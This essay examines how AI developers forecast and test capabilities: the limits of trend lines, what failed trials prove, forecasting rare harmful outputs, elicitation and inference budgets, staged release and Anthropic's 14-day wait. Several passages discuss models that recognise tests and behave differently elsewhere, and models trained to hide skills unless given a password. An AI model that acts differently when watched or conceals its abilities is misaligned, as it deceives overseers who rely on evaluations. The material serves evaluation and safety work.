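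This forecast is precise enough to score by 2030, unlike most of those from the 1960s. Its weak point is the assumption that progress in mathematics shows what will happen in other fields, which Patel had suggested earlier in the year in an interview titled *Grant Sanderson*. Computers can check many mathematical results, and AI had been improving faster in mathematics than in any other field. That makes mathematics a good guide to other fields with checkable results, including parts of AI research, and a weaker guide to the rest.

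The same interview contains a good forecast about the limits of such inferences. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a human can. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark for AI to pass. In the interview, Patel called this answer wise and correct.

People close to the research can also be surprised. In November 2026, METR published a report based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Its main finding, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that share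 from the public version of the report. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Mowshowitz judges this to be several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, while Naam judges that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is measuring the pace of research at a company and Naam is measuring the length of the tasks its staff can hand over to AI.

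### What a trend line can tell a forecaster

A trend line is most useful for forecasting a named measure over a short period. For example, the trend in March 2025 gave good reason to expect that AI models would complete much longer software tasks within two years, and they did. A trend line can also show when a forecast assumes that progress will suddenly stop. It is less reliable for predicting dates, because small differences in the pace of progress compound. It is even less reliable when the technology starts to affect its own rate of improvement, as AI may now be doing at Anthropic.

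The line also covers only the tasks somebody chose to measure. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, for example, nobody could have plotted its ability to do arithmetic by writing out the steps, because users had not yet discovered it. More data on its answers without written steps would not have revealed this ability. A forecaster can reduce the problem by tracking many tasks, but will still miss abilities on tasks that nobody measures.

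Nolfi suggests that a model that learns only to predict human writing should acquire only abilities that people already have, though it may become better at them than any person. If so, a list of human skills would be a fairly complete list of things to test. This limit does not apply to systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Developers now train language models partly by trial and error too, so they can no longer rely on the limit.

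## Testing and releasing a system whose abilities are not fully known

A test can show that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. When a language model fails a test, the cause may be the model, the wording of the prompt, a missing tool or bad luck. In July 2020 Gwern Branwen reminded other users of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (sampling means having the model generate answers). *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes the remark. Branwen added that after the overwhelming majority of failures, a different prompt or different settings eventually worked. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post by another user that month, also concludes that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

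Technologies other than AI also have unanticipated capabilities. Doctors long thought that beta-blockers would harm a failing heart, but trials in the 1990s showed that the drugs save lives when patients start on a low dose and increase it gradually.

Bowman (2023), a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, warns in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that one success is not strong evidence that a model can do a task in general, because it may have memorised that example. But positive results on a well-designed test are much more reliable than negative ones. Bowman knew of no test or analysis that could rule out surprises such as GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning.

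### What a run of failures can rule out

Testers learn more from failures when they repeat a trial many times. A model with a 1% success rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of failing all of 300 trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 failures in 300 trials are therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 1%. A 1% rate would produce about 10,000 successes in a million similar uses.

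A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of trials.

| Trials, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Successes at that rate in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The real rate may be zero in every row. But if a company is worried that an ability could do serious harm even once, it would need about three million trials to get the figure down to one success in a million uses. Few companies run that many trials of one ability.

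The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of later uses. OpenAI tested GPT-3's multiplication only by asking for the answer directly, so another two million tests would have measured that skill more precisely without revealing that writing out the steps helped. Similarly, a trial of thalidomide on adults who were not pregnant could not have revealed the harm to unborn children, however many people took part.

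A test can differ from ordinary use. Bowman points out that more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances in which developers train them, and so are more likely to learn to behave as expected there and differently elsewhere. If a model can recognise a test, even a very long run of harmless answers may be weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

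Testers can get more information from the same prompts by measuring how close each one came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A prompt that works once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail in a single trial, just like one that never works, but it is much more worrying when a million people are using the model.

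Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If p is the highest probability expected among n prompts, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

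Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest probability expected among 100 prompts is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and among 1,000 prompts is 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many prompts reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by the same proportion.

| Prompts | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
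| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing. According to the forecast, somebody among the next 99,000 may find a prompt that works quite often.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts for each, asking how to make it. From a test of 900 prompts, they forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, and 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and later use they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This improvement is useful because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. But a factor of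 ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated full answers to 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale word. They predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

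Small risks can also add up when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data.

Generating enough answers to measure a tiny probability takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs less. It steers a model towards the harmful behaviour, so that the behaviour appears more often, and then corrects the estimate for the steering. The paper also notes that Jones and colleagues' method requires access to the mix of prompts that people will use after release.

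That requirement limits the method's ability to reveal unanticipated capabilities. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens when the number of prompts grows while their kind stays the same, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users put models to new purposes. Yoshitaka Moriwaki, for example, had the idea of entering two proteins into AlphaFold 2 as one. DeepMind had been testing a different kind of input, and no extrapolation from those tests would have suggested his idea.

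### Prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training

Testers have to change the conditions of a test to find abilities it would ordinarily miss. Better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training can improve a model's results as much as making the model far larger would.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues gave an early estimate of how much elicitation matters. For improvements made after training, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the full GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so on those tests the tools were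 worth at least a twentyfold increase in training computing power.

| Method | Equivalent increase in training | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 times on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Written steps | More than 9 times on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
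| Calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 times on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 times on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 times on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. They cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At that price, 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest methods, at 0.01%, would cost $5,000. Many organisations could therefore afford to improve such a model even if they could never build one.

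These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues compared results from different papers rather than running their own experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers also tend to publish the methods that worked. A large gain on one benchmark doesn't mean the model is better at everything. For instance, training GPT-3 to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions and nothing on many other language tests.

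A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what users could get it to do with the access and money they will have. If users can download the weights, this includes anything they could add by cheap fine-tuning. If they can only type into a chat window, testers can leave fine-tuning out unless somebody might steal the weights. Whether further training reveals an ability or adds one matters less to the company than to a historian asking what GPT-3 could already do in 2020.

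### How much time to give the model

Newer models can work on one problem for hours, so test results increasingly depend on how long the testers let them continue. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added existing results from two of the institute's security tests.

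McFadyen and colleagues measured a model's budget in tokens, counting everything it read and wrote. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, evaluators usually allow about 64,000 tokens per question. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, or 78 times as many. On FrontierMath, they raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million. When the text grew too long for the model to handle, it replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half of the attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

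Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on both of those benchmarks, on a test of command-line work and on the security tests. Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. A tester who always uses the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

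Some results come from small samples, with only 12 problems from FrontierMath and one simulated network in the longer security test. The scores with right-or-wrong feedback are also more relevant to some uses than to others. An attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit works, so these scores are a fair guide to what an attacker could do. A patient who asks a model for a diagnosis gets no such signal, so the scores without feedback are more relevant.

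A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program around it that supplies tools and manages its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that published scores mix a model's abilities with the effects of its scaffold. If one team tests a model with an excellent scaffold and another tests a rival with a poor one, the difference in scores may reflect the teams' scaffolds more than the models' abilities. To separate the two effects, the study ran five models with each of three scaffolds on the same tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

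*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a test set-up unless it describes how those abilities were elicited. It cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation affected performance on certain tasks much more than switching to another version of the model did.

McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to publish a curve of score against budget instead of a single score, to describe the set-up, and to compare models over the same wide range of budgets. The low end of the curve shows what somebody with little money could do, and the high end shows what a rich company or a government could do. This is good advice for known tasks, but a complete curve for one task doesn't show how a model would do on a task nobody has tried.

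### When testers can stop

No test can prove that a system lacks an ability, so testers can reasonably stop when further tests are unlikely to change their decision. For example, if a company would restrict a model that can write exploits, and the model writes one reliably, the company knows enough to restrict it. More tests would only help the company choose the safeguards.

Showing that a model lacks a skill takes more work than showing that it has one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and uses a test that would reveal the skill 80% of the time if the model had it. If the model doesn't show the skill, the chance that it has it falls to about 5%, since 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.80) ≈ 0.048. If it also doesn't show the skill on an equally good test that works differently, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the second test repeats the same unsuitable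 prompt, the chance stays near 5%, however many times the test is run.

The 80% is the weak point in this calculation because it is often a guess. Testers can check it by training a model to hide a known skill unless given a password, then seeing whether colleagues without the password can find the skill. This check covers only skills that someone thought to hide.

If the score curve is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have not reached the limit of what the model can do. If it has levelled off, they still need to check why. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long texts can make scores level off before the model reaches its limit.

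A test that gives partial credit warns of a new capability earlier than one that records only a pass or fail. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks on which Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 abilities, and a program checks each one. According to Cheng and colleagues, every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the next stage. A model that completes most of the stages should be tested again even if it never completes the last. Some runs also included messages that urged the model to continue if it stopped early, which was an easy way to check whether it could have gone further.

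Testers can reasonably stop looking for a specific ability when scores have levelled off for reasons they understand, several different methods have failed to find it, and people outside the team have also tried. How many methods they need depends on the possible harm, so an afternoon of testing may be enough if the only concern is that a model might write bad poetry.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer". A company would apply its protections when a model reached a level of ability somewhat below the one it considered dangerous, to allow for improvements that users or researchers might find after release. The buffer's size is hard to choose because the gains varied so much from task to task. A large buffer would also restrict some harmless models.

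### Collingridge's dilemma

A company eventually has to decide whether to release what it has tested. David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied how society can control technology, described the difficulty in 1980. A technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

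A technology becomes harder to control as people build other things around it. A city that discovers in its first year of car ownership that cars cause traffic jams can still change its street plan. Fifty years later, the change is harder to make because the city has suburbs that people can reach only by car.

Collingridge's best-known answer to the problem of control was that people should prefer decisions they can correct, and keep looking for mistakes. He also recommended keeping several technical options available, choosing technologies that still work tolerably after someone makes an error, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. A system of many small units usually leaves more options than a few very large ones. For example, a country with 50 small power stations can experiment by replacing one more easily than a country with two giant ones can.

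Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect most of these answers. They also question the idea of control itself and ask who gets to exercise it. Advocates of "responsible innovation" have tried to reduce early ignorance by consulting a wide range of people while a technology is still being developed. Critics reply that these consultations often have little influence, with the real decisions made elsewhere, and that they may concern only how to introduce a technology somebody has already chosen.

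But early ignorance is rarely complete. Collingridge thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes even when they knew little about a new technology. Long before Mythos Preview became good at exploiting software, Anthropic expected its models to gain this ability, and it could have prepared without knowing when that would happen. The dilemma is most serious for capabilities that nobody has thought of, because nobody can prepare for them specifically.

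Reversing a decision does not always undo its effects. Thalidomide's makers could withdraw the drug, but this did nothing for the children it had already harmed. Builders therefore have to ask both whether they can stop a test or release and how much damage it could do before they stop it.

The dilemma becomes harder when a technology changes quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. People may have very little time when they know enough to act and can still do so easily.

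Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies adopt rough safety rules now and revise them often, as they do with their products. Rules written too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. One example of such a rule is an if-then commitment, a promise to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. He thinks critics should worry less about whether an early version is rigorous and more about how often the company revises it and whether later versions answer the questions it left open.

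This would make the rules correctable, as Collingridge wanted. But a company can revise a rule only after noticing that it failed, so the approach works best when the first failures are small. A company that writes its own rules can also revise them to suit itself, so frequent revision is a good sign only if outsiders can see what changed and why.

### Wide release or a few users at a time

The best argument for releasing a new technology widely is that users find things its builders miss, as Dario Amodei acknowledged when he spoke of having to deploy a model to a million people. Wide release also brings the benefits sooner and lets people the technology might harm examine it for themselves.

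The argument for restricting release is that a million people may discover a harmful capability before the builders can respond. Bowman warns that some risks, such as help with unconventional weapons, may be impossible to reduce adequately if people discover them only after release.

Developers of AI models have several options between secrecy and giving the model away.

| Form of release | Who can look for new uses | What the developer can take back |
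|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Staff | Access, unless somebody steals the model |
| Selected partners | The partners' staff, often for agreed purposes | Access |
| Public access on the developer's computers | Anyone who signs up or pays | Access, or particular uses of it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, who can also retrain the model | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

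AlphaFold 2 shows the advantage of downloadable weights. Outsiders quickly found a valuable new use for it, partly because they had the weights and didn't need anyone's permission. The case for releasing weights is much weaker when a mistake could have severe consequences, because a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can't remove it from downloaded copies or see what people do with them.

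A staged release is meant to provide some of the benefits of wide use while limiting the damage. Suppose one use in 10,000 causes harm the developer did not foresee, and people report it immediately. If the developer allows a million uses before checking the reports, it should expect about 100 harmful ones. Suppose instead it allows 1,000 uses, then 10,000, then 100,000, checks the reports after each stage, and stops if it finds any harm. It would almost certainly discover the problem by the end of the third stage, after an average of about four harmful uses.

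Real harms are harder to catch. Some take months to appear, so a stage that lasts a week will miss them. Victims may not know what harmed them or whom to tell. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, large software companies that receive a model to fix their own products are unlikely to test it as a criminal would, or to play a text adventure with it. A developer can partly correct for this by including people with unusual jobs and problems in the early stages, and by paying some of them to look for trouble.

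Staged release also delays good discoveries. In the same example, a helpful use that appears once in 100,000 trials would probably not be found until the third stage or later. If each stage lasts three months, some people will wait most of a year for it. The developer may not notice this delay, because people don't complain about missing a use that hasn't been found yet.

The choice between a wide and a staged release should therefore depend mainly on the worst plausible mistake. Wide release suits a technology whose failures do little harm and are easy to notice, such as an early phonograph or a program that suggests recipes. A staged release makes more sense when harm could be severe, slow to appear or impossible to undo. But a developer can judge only from what it already knows, and an unanticipated capability may change what the worst plausible mistake is. That is a reason to keep the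 early stages small even when the known risks are modest.

One company's restrictions on a system work only for a limited time if others can build something similar. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a few months before comparable models appeared, which was still useful because they could fix flaws in that time. Such a delay achieves much less if nobody uses it to prepare.

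### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A company can also use a new model internally before releasing it, including for research on the next model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A frontier model here means one that advances on the company's best existing models. The aim, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, is to stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

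In the same announcement, Anthropic also said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay. The delay had let the company move staff to security work, and they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

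A fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If Anthropic needed six months between models, an extra 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. If AI cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by nearly half. If each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models became at research, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six. The 14-day rule would barely slow development at today's pace, but it could matter if models began to improve themselves very quickly.

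Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic follows the rule. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, and the company decides what counts as capabilities research. The article makes a similar complaint about the training delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It concedes that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in a securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

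The objection about exempt research is stronger. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, but it may also make the model more useful for building the next one. Independent evaluators could help enforce the distinction between exempt research and other work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators based inside the company, with access similar to that of employees. They would still need the freedom to publish what they found.

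Amodei also wants laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would depend heavily on how well testers elicit a model's abilities. If the official test allowed too few tokens or used a poor scaffold, a model could be well above the legal threshold and still pass. Legislators would need to specify how hard testers must try, or set the threshold low enough to allow for abilities the test misses.

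Two weeks is also a short time to learn what a model can do. Outsiders took only four days to find that AlphaFold 2 could predict complexes, but GPT-3's users took about two months to discover that it did arithmetic better in written steps. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered both discoveries, but only if those outsiders had been able to use the models during it. Anthropic's rule keeps a new model away from capabilities research but doesn't give outsiders access to it, so only the company's own staff and evaluators can discover unexpected capabilities in those 14 days.
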